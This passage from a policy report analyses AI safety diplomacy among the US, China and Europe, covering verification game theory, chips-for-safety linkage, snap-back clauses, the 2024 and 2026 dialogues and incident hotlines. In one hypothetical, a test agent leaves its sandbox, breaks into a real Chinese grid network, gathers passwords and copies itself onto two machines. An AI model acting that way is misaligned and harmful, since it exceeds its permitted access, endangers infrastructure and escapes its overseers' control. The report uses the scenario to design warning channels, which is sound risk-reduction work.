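False alarms raise the required detection rate, because compliance no longer guarantees continued cooperation. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant government with probability f in each round, and the accusation ends the agreement, the required rate rises by f(T − P)/(R − P). At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the agreement has a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten rounds even if nobody cheats.

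A temporary suspension limits the damage from mistakes, but it also deters less. With T at 5, d at 0.9 and no false alarms, a four-round suspension deters cheating only if the detection rate is at least 0.32, compared with 0.11 if cooperation ends permanently. With T at 11, a four-round suspension would not deter cheating even if it were always detected. Temporary suspensions are therefore better suited to agreements where the temptation to cheat is small.

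The two sides may be in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself too. This could describe two governments that both believe a race would end in an AI that nobody controls. Suppose a government gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. It should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other side will. If being the only one to hold back would be a disaster, worth −10, it needs to be about 85 percent sure that the other side will hold back. Penalties add little in this game, and good information about the other side's conduct can be enough to sustain restraint.

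### When the threat or the promise is hollow

A government can credibly threaten to suspend cooperation only if it could do without it. Suppose European experts are helping a Chinese developer stop its model from explaining how to make a pathogen. If China then breaks a promise on another subject and the experts withdraw, the model stays dangerous and Europeans are among those at risk. Chinese officials can see this too, so they have little reason to believe the threat. The payoffs in the worked example don't reflect this problem, because they are based on the assumption that the injured side will carry out its punishment however much that harms it.

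Sheehan expects governments to do safety work half-heartedly when it is a concession, so the promise itself may also mean little. A regulator that runs tests only because an agreement requires them can choose easy questions and ignore dangers the agreement does not list without breaking its terms.

This objection is strong against promises to "take a risk seriously" or do more research, since outsiders can hardly measure effort, but weaker against a promise to publish a test result or delay a release. Companies obey many domestic safety rules without enthusiasm, and companies that test reluctantly still find some faults.

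Conditions about motives work even less well. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments pledged not to hack for business secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls the pledge unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

### Chips for safety

In the most disputed form of linkage, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for China committing to stronger safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls this "chips for safety" and argues that the American government should reject it, as it did in 2024. The press article *MAD problem* cites people familiar with that year's Geneva talks, who said the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted the controls.

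Linkage has respectable theoretical support. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed formally that players in several prisoner's dilemmas at once can sometimes cooperate where they could not in one game alone. In the worked example with the large prize, inspectors needed a detection rate of 0.44. If a government that cheated on AI also lost trade benefits worth 6 per round, a rate of 0.11 would be enough. But linkage also spreads failures, since a false alarm about AI would damage trade and a trade dispute could end the AI agreement.

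Chips are awkward to offer in exchange for a testing rule because a delivered chip keeps working for years, while the Chinese government can drop the rule or quietly stop enforcing it. McGuire notes that ending chip sales would take a few years to have its full effect. An American company could cut off rented computing power almost at once, provided it knew which customers were Chinese.

Mallaby is the best-known advocate of considering the trade. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, Mallaby described supporting the controls in 2023, then changing position after eight days in China and about 30 conversations about AI, in which people raised safety unprompted. Mallaby argued that the controls had left China only about six months behind, so the United States would lose little by loosening them for the right agreement. The agreement would require both governments to review powerful models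 before release and prevent developers from publishing the weights. Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally and admits the evidence is thin. The Chinese translator of Mallaby's book had warned that the Communist Party was not very willing to do anything except accelerate.

McGuire replies that the controls will matter more as models need more compute. McGuire estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce at most about 4 percent as much AI computing power this year as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and under Huawei's own plans the gap will grow to seventeen times in two years. If this is right, the United States would be giving up a growing advantage in return for a promise.

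Whether an offer of chips can win China's cooperation depends largely on whether China still wants them. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese leaders would rather accept weaker domestic chips for a time than depend permanently on a supplier that the American government can cut off. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to China's reduced urgency. An offer of chips may therefore be worth less to China each year, even if McGuire is right that Chinese companies are short of compute.

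China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, takes three conditions for economic leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The side applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Advanced chips meet the second condition better than most goods, because Huawei cannot yet replace them. The third condition is the obstacle if the demand is to stop releasing open-weight models, because Chinese companies have built their business on them.

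Americans also disagree about whether tighter controls help or hinder talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Bessent's view that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. It also quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks that denying China technology while calling its progress illicit will make technical talks harder. Events in November 2026 give Bessent some support. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on a Monday, and that Thursday Trump and Xi held a meeting in Shenzhen that Ng (2026) described as warm despite the dispute, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the meeting is weak evidence against Triolo's warning, which concerns deeper technical work, because the talks committed neither side to much.

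Selling chips to China in exchange for general promises about safety is a bad trade for the United States, mainly because the United States could not take the chips back. Rented computing power would be easier to withdraw, although Chinese companies would keep any model they had trained on it. The November rule moves American policy away from renting, because it also covers data centres that rent "significant volumes" of capacity to Chinese companies, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

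### Modules and small steps

The modular agreements that Stec recommends partly solve the problem of hollow threats, because a government can choose which modules to make conditional. Before attaching a condition, it should ask whether carrying out the threat would leave it worse off. A government can usually withhold funding, computing time or places on a joint project without harming itself. Withholding warnings about an attack or an escaped AI system would usually leave it worse off, so the incident channel that ABC News reported in September should continue whatever happens elsewhere.

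Separate modules also deter cheating less than linked ones, because a government that breaks one module loses only the benefit attached to it. Inspectors therefore need to detect cheating more reliably, so modules work best for small commitments whose results are easy to see.

Starting small reduces the temptation to cheat at each stage. It also makes terms easier to settle, because neither side has to live with a bad bargain for long. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a version of this during the Cold War. One side would announce a small concession, carry it out and invite the other side to respond, while keeping enough strength to protect itself if the other side did not.

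For AI, ChinaTalk suggests starting with one or two narrow subjects. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Neither step requires large concessions. But a government that complies while the stakes are low may cheat once they are high, so a good record on small commitments is weak evidence that it would obey a limit on frontier training.

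### Snap-back clauses

Under an ordinary agreement, ministers have to decide to punish a breach, and they can usually find reasons to wait, such as an approaching summit or an exporter who would lose business. A snap-back clause withdraws the benefit unless someone acts to keep it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained such a clause. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

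A benefit that expires regularly has a similar effect. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments extended their trade truce by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported Bessent's view that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but falling behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. The short extension kept some pressure on China but also left companies unsure what tariffs they would face. China complied only partly even with benchmarks this easy to count, so an agreement should state what happens when one side delivers only part of what it promised.

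Suppose the EU and China set up a joint project on biological risks from AI, and the EU lets Chinese safety researchers use European computers. A benchmark and snap-back clause could work like this:

- **Commitment:** From 1 July 2027, the Cyberspace Administration of China makes developers run an agreed biological-misuse test before they publish the weights of any model above a set size. It publishes each result before the release.
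- **Evidence:** The European AI Office compares the published results with the Chinese models available for download, and repeats the test on some of them.
- **Benefit:** The EU provides computing time in blocks of three months.
- **Trigger:** A large model appears without a result, or a repeated test differs from the published result by more than an agreed margin.
- **Response:** The Chinese regulator has 30 days to explain or correct the problem. Otherwise the next block does not begin, and the EU needs no vote to stop it.
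- **Recovery:** Computing time resumes once the regulator has published the missing result and three months have passed without another breach.
- **Exemption:** Warnings about incidents and newly discovered dangers continue throughout.

Detection would be likely, because anyone can see when a developer publishes an open-weight model. The 30 days and the agreed margin would protect China against false alarms but slow the response. The EU would lose little by stopping, and the commitment does not require anyone to judge Chinese motives. But European computers rely heavily on American chips, so the organisers would have to check that American export rules allowed the arrangement.

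Free computing time might persuade a regulator to publish test results it could easily produce, but it would not persuade China to hold back a model that its leaders considered vital. It also could not support a limit on training, because one successful secret run might be worth more than years of access to European computers.

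## Statements, dialogues and incident alerts

Governments use the word "communication" for three activities that need different people and different rules. They publish statements about their meetings, mostly for domestic audiences and other governments. They hold dialogues to learn what the other side fears and what it is doing about it. They also send urgent warnings, which are useful only if someone reads them in time. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments issued many statements about AI, held a small amount of dialogue and promised to set up a channel for warnings.

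### Who controls the story of a visit

The host of a diplomatic visit decides when to confirm the date, whom the visitor meets and what the cameras see. It can usually publish its account before the visitor gets home. If a European minister spends an hour on tests for biological misuse and two minutes on trade, the host can write mostly about trade. A guest who wants to keep AI separate from subjects such as Taiwan cannot do so in the host's account. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting had one sentence on AI. The next sentence reported Xi telling the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and the account ended with Trump stating that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

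American officials also shape the record. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after the Washington summit in September, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government continued to call it AI.

A visit can also delay measures the host dislikes, without anyone in Beijing asking for the delay. Suppose a European government plans to restrict a Chinese supplier in the same week that its digital minister hopes to visit. While the Chinese side leaves the date unconfirmed, the officials who spent months arranging the trip will suggest waiting until it is over. Afterwards they will have goodwill to protect and perhaps another visit to arrange. Reuters reported in May 2023 that the US State Department had held back export controls and human rights sanctions while it tried to limit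 the damage from that year's dispute over a Chinese balloon.

Stec's playbook for European governments recommends a risk assessment before any such meeting. For a visit about AI, it could be a two-page note that covers:

- each measure affecting China that falls due within two months of the visit, and who has the power to postpone it
- the phrases the host will probably want, and the wording the delegation can accept
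- the partner governments that should hear about the visit before the press does
- what the delegation will publish if the talks produce nothing

The government would then publish the purpose of the trip before the minister leaves. It might announce that the minister will ask how China's internet regulator tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, and will describe the European tests in return. It should add that measures on Chinese suppliers have their own timetable. This is the most useful part of the announcement, because journalists and parliament would notice if the timetable slipped.

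An early statement cannot stop the host from publishing a misleading account, though it gives others something to compare that account with. However, a minister who announces an aim and returns without achieving it has failed publicly, which tempts the delegation to accept weak wording and call it success. Governments can reduce this temptation by describing the visit as an attempt to learn.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

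Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra and Center led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese government complained about American restrictions on its AI industry and asked for the United Nations to be the main forum. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

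Of the reasons already given for the lapse, the dispute over chip controls probably mattered most, since China included it in its public account of the meeting. The delegations were mismatched because the foreign ministry led China's, but the mismatch is easy to exaggerate. According to the Chinese government, its delegation also included officials from the agencies responsible for science, economic planning, industry and the internet.

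Despite the failure in Geneva, the leaders agreed on a statement about AI and nuclear weapons that November. That agreement was one sentence about nuclear command and needed only the leaders' consent. A continuing exchange about how models fail also needs officials who know about the failures and have permission to discuss them.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) says they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says they discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. Most likely, they agreed in principle and left the arrangements for later.

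Relations were unfriendly in the months in between. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model. They said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. The United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the meeting was a success because both sides had committed to continuing, and that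 "substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. One clear advantage over Geneva is that He and Bessent can each reach their president. But AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and export controls, and either side may be tempted to trade one for another. Neither the Treasury nor the commerce ministry tests models or handles cyberattacks.

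At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments published separate texts. The table is based on the passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted from each.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
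| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The texts plainly come from one negotiated draft. The difference in names would be harmless for the dialogue alone, but it matters more for a warning system, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind and researchers do not. If the term is read literally, a channel for superintelligence incidents would not cover anything that has happened so far. The negotiators presumably did not mean that, but neither text defines an incident.

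"By November" would also allow the United States to count a conversation in October as the promised exchange, whereas "in November" would not.

Chinese officials publicly supported the dialogue but revealed little about it. On 28 September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking through it and repeated that the United Nations should be central to governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). When a reporter asked on 8 October for a date and whether senior officials would attend, another spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. The answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which led in Geneva, is not in charge this time.

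The best public guide to what the Chinese side wanted from November is a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had left specific questions for the next round because time was too short in September. The commentary named three subjects, which were a common way of classifying AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a discussion that includes more countries. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought California could try out cooperation before the federal government was ready.

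On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet described progress differently. Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging, saying that each side had heard the other's perspective in conversations "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

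Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle the difference over regulation that Euronews had reported. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety. The Chinese account did not mention the new dialogue or the incident channel, but it announced that the two countries would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

The terms of the military agreement that Bessent announced the next day are unclear. His wording, as quoted by AsiaOne, shifted from human involvement in "any military decisions" to a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted, if either.

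By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of a November round. The round may have been postponed, held without an announcement, or replaced by the technical conversations Rubio mentioned. No participants, agenda or results have become public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Dialogue can be worthwhile even without an agreement. The former American officials in Chow's article argued that talks would give their government some insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can see this too, which gives them a reason to say little. The best questions are therefore ones that each side gains from answering, such as which agency would take charge if a model escaped its developer's control. A government that answers this makes it easier for others to warn it.

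### An AI agent in the wrong network

An incident channel is for when one side needs information within hours. Lim and Kok recall that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. If the target had been Chinese, the American government would have had to explain the attack to China.

Suppose an American company is testing whether an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can break into the simulated network of a power company. A configuration error leaves the agent connected to the internet. At 2 a.m. Chinese time, it finds a maintenance login for a real grid operator in Guangdong and treats it as part of the exercise. Over three hours, it maps the network, collects passwords and leaves copies of itself on two machines.

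The operator's engineers notice the intrusion at five in the morning. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious cyber incident, so officials in Beijing will know by about six. They will see an intruder that came from American servers, exploited an unknown flaw, moved faster than a human team and asked for no ransom. Military hackers preparing to cut off the electricity in a future war would leave similar traces.

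It is early afternoon in California, and the company may not have noticed anything. When it does, its engineers will stop the agent and call the lawyers. California law requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Chinese government could therefore know about the intrusion long before anyone in the White House does.

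Even the company's sensible precautions might look hostile from Guangdong. The intruder disappears just as the engineers begin to study it, like a hacker covering their tracks. If the American government then reports a testing accident, a government caught spying would claim the same. If it asks for the operator's records to investigate, it may seem to be trying to find out how much the defenders saw.

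A rough calculation shows how much an alert could help. Suppose Chinese analysts initially put the probability of an attack at 80 percent and of an accident at 20 percent. They expect the American government to send an alert after 60 percent of accidents. They expect an attacker to send a false alert 10 percent of the time, but to send one with details that help the defenders, such as where the two copies are and how to remove them, only 2 percent of the time.

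| What the analysts receive | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because no channel exists | 80% |
| A bare alert | 40% |
| An alert with details that an attacker would want to hide | 12% |
| Silence, on a channel that reports 60% of accidents | 90% |
| Silence, on a channel that reports 95% of accidents | 99% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of them. A bare apology leaves much of the suspicion in place, while information that an attacker would be harmed by revealing removes most of it. The last two rows show that once a channel exists, silence becomes evidence of guilt, and the better the channel's reputation, the stronger that evidence is. If a government promises to report accidents but its own companies don't tell it about them, the promise could therefore make a misunderstanding more likely.

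If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack a European hospital, the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the hospital does. The channel therefore needs to let each government ask whether the other is responsible for an incident, as well as report its own, and an honest "we don't know" should be an acceptable answer.

### What the channel needs

On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, which could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The table lists rules that would meet these requirements and that the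 two governments could plausibly accept.

| Requirement | A workable rule |
|---|---|
| Staff | A desk on each side with a duty officer at all hours, a technical specialist on call and people who can write in both languages |
| Threshold | A duty to report unauthorised entry into the other country's critical infrastructure, or a dangerous model spreading outside its developer's control; other warnings are optional |
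| First message | What happened and when, which systems are affected, whether it is still going on, what the sender has done, what it does not yet know |
| Authentication | Codes exchanged in person beforehand, plus confirmation through an embassy |
| Reply | Acknowledgement within 30 minutes, first questions or findings within six hours, updates at agreed times |

Negotiators will find it hardest to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. If the threshold is too low, the desks will exchange notices about every chatbot malfunction and stop reading them carefully, but if it is too high, a company will spend the first day arguing that its incident does not qualify. Yuyuan Tantian asks which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, and agreeing on a general definition could take years. A list of examples would be quicker to agree on, and the two desks could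 add to it after each real case.

Authentication matters more for AI hotlines than it did for older ones, because software can now imitate a minister's voice. An AI agent that has broken into a government network might also read or alter messages there, so the desks should use equipment separate from their ordinary networks.

Such a channel can be judged each year by whether companies use it, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that company involvement is the missing element. An American duty officer cannot report an accident that a developer has kept to itself, so each government would have to require its developers to call the desk within an hour or two of discovering a reportable incident, even if they do not yet know the cause.

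The Chinese commentary also raises the question of what should happen to a side that fails to report. Penalties make some sense, since a promise without consequences is easy to ignore. But they would also punish an official who discovers an accident two days late and must decide whether to report it. It would be better to accept late reports without penalty and hold a joint review afterwards. Deliberate concealment could still have consequences in other areas of the relationship.

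### Lessons from earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed text instead of speech, which left less room for mistranslation and gave each side time to think. Each government supplied the coding tapes for its own messages through its embassy, and operators tested the line around the clock.

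The hotline was most useful when one side had to explain something that looked threatening. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, and the United States sent aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders what the aircraft were for. A message about a runaway AI agent would likewise explain something that could look threatening to the other side.

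The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments opened in 1988, are a closer model for AI than the leaders' line. Their staff exchange routine notifications, such as those about missile launches, so they know the equipment and the forms before a crisis. Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" in the title of their essay, and regular minor notices would create one. The AI desks could start by notifying each other of false alarms and scheduled exercises.

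The United States and China have had hotlines since 1998, with worse results. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats again spent hours trying to reach someone with authority. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior Asia official, complained in 2021 that the hotline had "rung in an empty room". In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

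One exception came in October 2020, when the Chinese general Li Zuocheng took a call from General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer. Intelligence had suggested that Chinese leaders feared the United States was about to attack, and Milley called to assure Li that it was not.

Incident alerts can go unanswered because Chinese officials are reluctant to speak before the leadership has settled its position, and they are least likely to have instructions in a sudden crisis. Equipment has rarely been the problem. A rule requiring the duty officer to reply "received, we are looking into it" could help a little, because the officer would not need new permission and the reply would not commit China to anything.

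The other difficulty is political. Chinese leaders have used silence to show displeasure, and in August 2022 they cancelled several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists also argue that reliable crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. This argument is weaker for AI accidents, which could start in either country and do not depend on ships or aircraft. It would be somewhat stronger if an AI incident happened during a confrontation over Taiwan.

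In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, ABC News reported. If civilian officials run the AI channel, the armed forces may hear of an intrusion into a power grid before those officials do. The military and AI desks should have a standing instruction to forward messages to each other. Otherwise the military could prepare a response to an apparent attack that civilian officials already know was an accident.

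### What a European government could set up for itself

The September agreement does not directly benefit Europe, but an American company's agent could easily be running on rented servers in Frankfurt or Dublin when it enters a Chinese network. Chinese investigators would see a European IP address, and the German or Irish government would have to explain an incident it had not caused and knew nothing about.

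A member state could prepare for this without waiting for China or the other members. Its national cybersecurity centre already has staff on duty at night, and could take on AI incidents with a few extra specialists and a translator. The government would need to decide in advance who may send a warning abroad. If each warning needs approval from the foreign minister, the interior minister and the company's lawyers, it will arrive after the Chinese side has reached its own conclusion.

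The desk also needs prompt reports from companies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in 2025, allows two days for a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for one on a serious cybersecurity breach. Those periods are far too long for a warning, though they may suit a regulator that wants an accurate report. A national government could ask developers and data centres to telephone immediately and send the written report on the existing schedule.

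CNCERT, the Chinese centre for responding to cyber emergencies, is the natural first contact in China because it already exchanges technical information with its foreign counterparts. Its engineers could remove a malicious program before diplomats had reached each other. But they could not assure Chinese leaders that no attack was under way, so the embassy in Beijing should deliver the same message to the foreign ministry.

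None of this requires China to promise to reciprocate. A European government can send the first warning, with details the recipient can check, and see how long the answer takes. It should also send an announced test message on a quiet weekend. If nobody in Beijing replies by Monday, the government will have learned outside an emergency that it needs another contact.

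## Coordination within Europe and with partners

A European government can warn China about a runaway AI agent without anyone's permission. But it is in a weaker position when it wants something in return for help, because Chinese officials can often get the same help from one of its neighbours.

Governments can coordinate their dealings with China in several ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

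| Form of coordination | What the governments do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Tell each other what they plan to offer and what they have learned | Germany hears about a French research offer before China does |
| Giving the same message | Raise the same point in separate meetings | Three ministers ask how China tests models for biological misuse |
| Agreeing red lines | Decide in advance what none of them will offer or accept | No government funds a laboratory that hides its test results |
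| Acting at the same time | Start or stop a benefit together | All of them suspend computing time after the same breach |
| Pooling verification | Share evidence and experts, and accept one finding | One team's repeat of a Chinese test counts for everyone |

Sharing information and repeating a common message require almost nothing of a government, while red lines and joint action limit what it can do later. Pooled verification may oblige it to act on a finding by a partner's experts, even if that harms its own companies.

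### How one offer undercuts the rest

Suppose France, Germany and Spain each consider giving Chinese safety researchers time on a supercomputer. In return, each wants the CAC, China's internet regulator, to publish the results of its tests for biological misuse. Suppose also that Chinese officials rate the downside of publishing at 12 points. They rate the first offer at 20 points, a second at 6 more and a third at 3 more, because the researchers mainly need one good machine.

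If all three governments insist on the condition, China gains 29 − 12 = 17 by publishing and nothing by refusing. If Spain drops the condition, China still gains 17 by publishing but gains 20 by refusing, so it takes the Spanish computer and publishes nothing. France and Germany then get neither the test results nor a partnership, while Spain improves its relations with China.

The table compares this case with one in which each offer adds the same amount, 10.

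| Governments that keep the condition | One machine is nearly enough | Each offer adds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Publish 17, refuse 0 | Publish 18, refuse 0 |
| Two | Publish 17, refuse 20 | Publish 18, refuse 10 |
| One | Publish 17, refuse 26 | Publish 18, refuse 20 |

When each offer adds 10, the condition still holds after one defection but not after two. Market access adds up in roughly this way, because a company that can sell in Spain still wants to sell in Germany. With knowledge, the first offer provides nearly all the value, because once a British expert has explained how to test for a dangerous capability, a second explanation adds very little.

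Each government is tempted to behave like Spain and offer China what its partners are withholding, so the partners face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. But Spain may have undercut the others by accident, since an official in Madrid who approves a research visit might never hear that Paris is withholding one. A shared list of planned offers would prevent such accidents. Deliberate undercutting is harder to stop, because the other governments would need something to withhold from the one responsible, such as access to their pooled test results.

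In January 2026 Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, became the fourth leader of an American ally to visit Beijing that month, after the leaders of South Korea, Canada and Finland. The German chancellor was expected in February, according to Arab News' *Starmer and Xi call for deeper UK-China ties*. Nothing suggests that these governments undercut each other on AI. But every delegation wants something to announce, and Chinese officials were probably the only people who knew what each government had offered.

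### The EU's talks with China

The EU has two official channels with China for digital policy. In the technical one, which began in 2009, a Commission department and China's industry ministry discuss information and communication technology. The other, the High-level Digital Dialogue, first met in September 2020. Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová and Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing chaired its second meeting in Beijing on 18 September 2023.

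The European Commission reported that the EU and China "exchanged views" on AI at a meeting in 2023. The Commission presented the draft AI Act and stressed human rights, but neither side made a commitment about AI. The meeting's one concrete result was an action plan on unsafe products sold online, under which the Commission and China's customs administration would exchange information quickly and hold regular workshops. The two sides also agreed to resume their ICT dialogue, which had not been held since 2020.

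There is no public sign of a third high-level meeting. In spring 2026, a European Commission page on digital ties with Asia still listed the 2023 meeting as the latest, and it listed no recent session of the ICT dialogue, which it described as annual. In June the Commission reviewed a year of digital diplomacy in *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), a note circulated by the Council of the European Union. The note covers partners from Japan to Kenya and Armenia but does not mention China. A technical meeting could have taken place without publicity, but a meeting between a Commission vice-president and a Chinese vice-premier would probably have been reported.

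The EU's account of its July 2025 summit with China, the EEAS's *25th EU-China summit* (2025), also does not mention AI. The EU complained about access to China's digital market, unclear data rules and cyberattacks from China. But the same document includes a joint statement on climate, a new dialogue on financial regulation and the revival of a working group on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, so cold relations do not fully explain the omission. The drugs group is a good model for AI because it deals with criminals whom both sides want to stop and needs specialists more than ministers.

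The EU also called off an economic dialogue with China because China had made no progress on trade, according to a Financial Times report relayed in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *EU-China High Level Economic and Trade Dialogue canceled*. Ministers resumed talks in June 2026 with the first Trade and Investment Consultations, which aim for a more balanced relationship, according to the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Šefčovič and Minister Wang* (2026). Cancelling was a reasonable tactic in a trade dispute, but it would be a poor one for talks about AI accidents, because Europe needs those talks as much as China does.

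Most European contact with China on AI has been unofficial. At four meetings on military AI in 2024 and 2025, experts discussed the case of a misidentified ship. According to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they also discussed who would be accountable if an AI-enabled weapon caused unintended harm on land. They wanted armed forces to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to intervene. The known result of the meetings is a recommendation to hold more of them.

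In September 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society in Brussels, met its Chinese counterpart in Hangzhou. *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (Wang, 2026), a report for a Chinese state website, described broad agreement that no country could manage AI's risks alone. A Chinese participant, Miao Wei, called for police cooperation against cross-border AI-enabled crime, a proposal officials could take up. A French trade unionist suggested cooperation on chip production, which is awkward while the Dutch government restricts exports of chip-making machines to China. The suggestion shows how easily Chinese hosts can hear two European positions. The committee only advises the EU, so nothing said in Hangzhou was binding.

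### France, Britain and Germany

France obtained the most formal text, a ten-point declaration on AI that Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued during Xi's state visit in May 2024. The two countries promised to address AI's risks, protect personal data and the rights of people whose work AI systems use, and build on the work of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Nearly all of the declaration was too general to check. The exceptions were China's willingness to take part in the AI summit that France would host in 2025 and its invitation to France to attend a high-level meeting in Shanghai, both reported in Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024).

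Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who had chaired the digital dialogue with the EU, attended the Paris summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative (Xinhua, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries*, 2025). China and France both signed the summit's general statement on inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain, France's main partners in AI safety, declined to sign.

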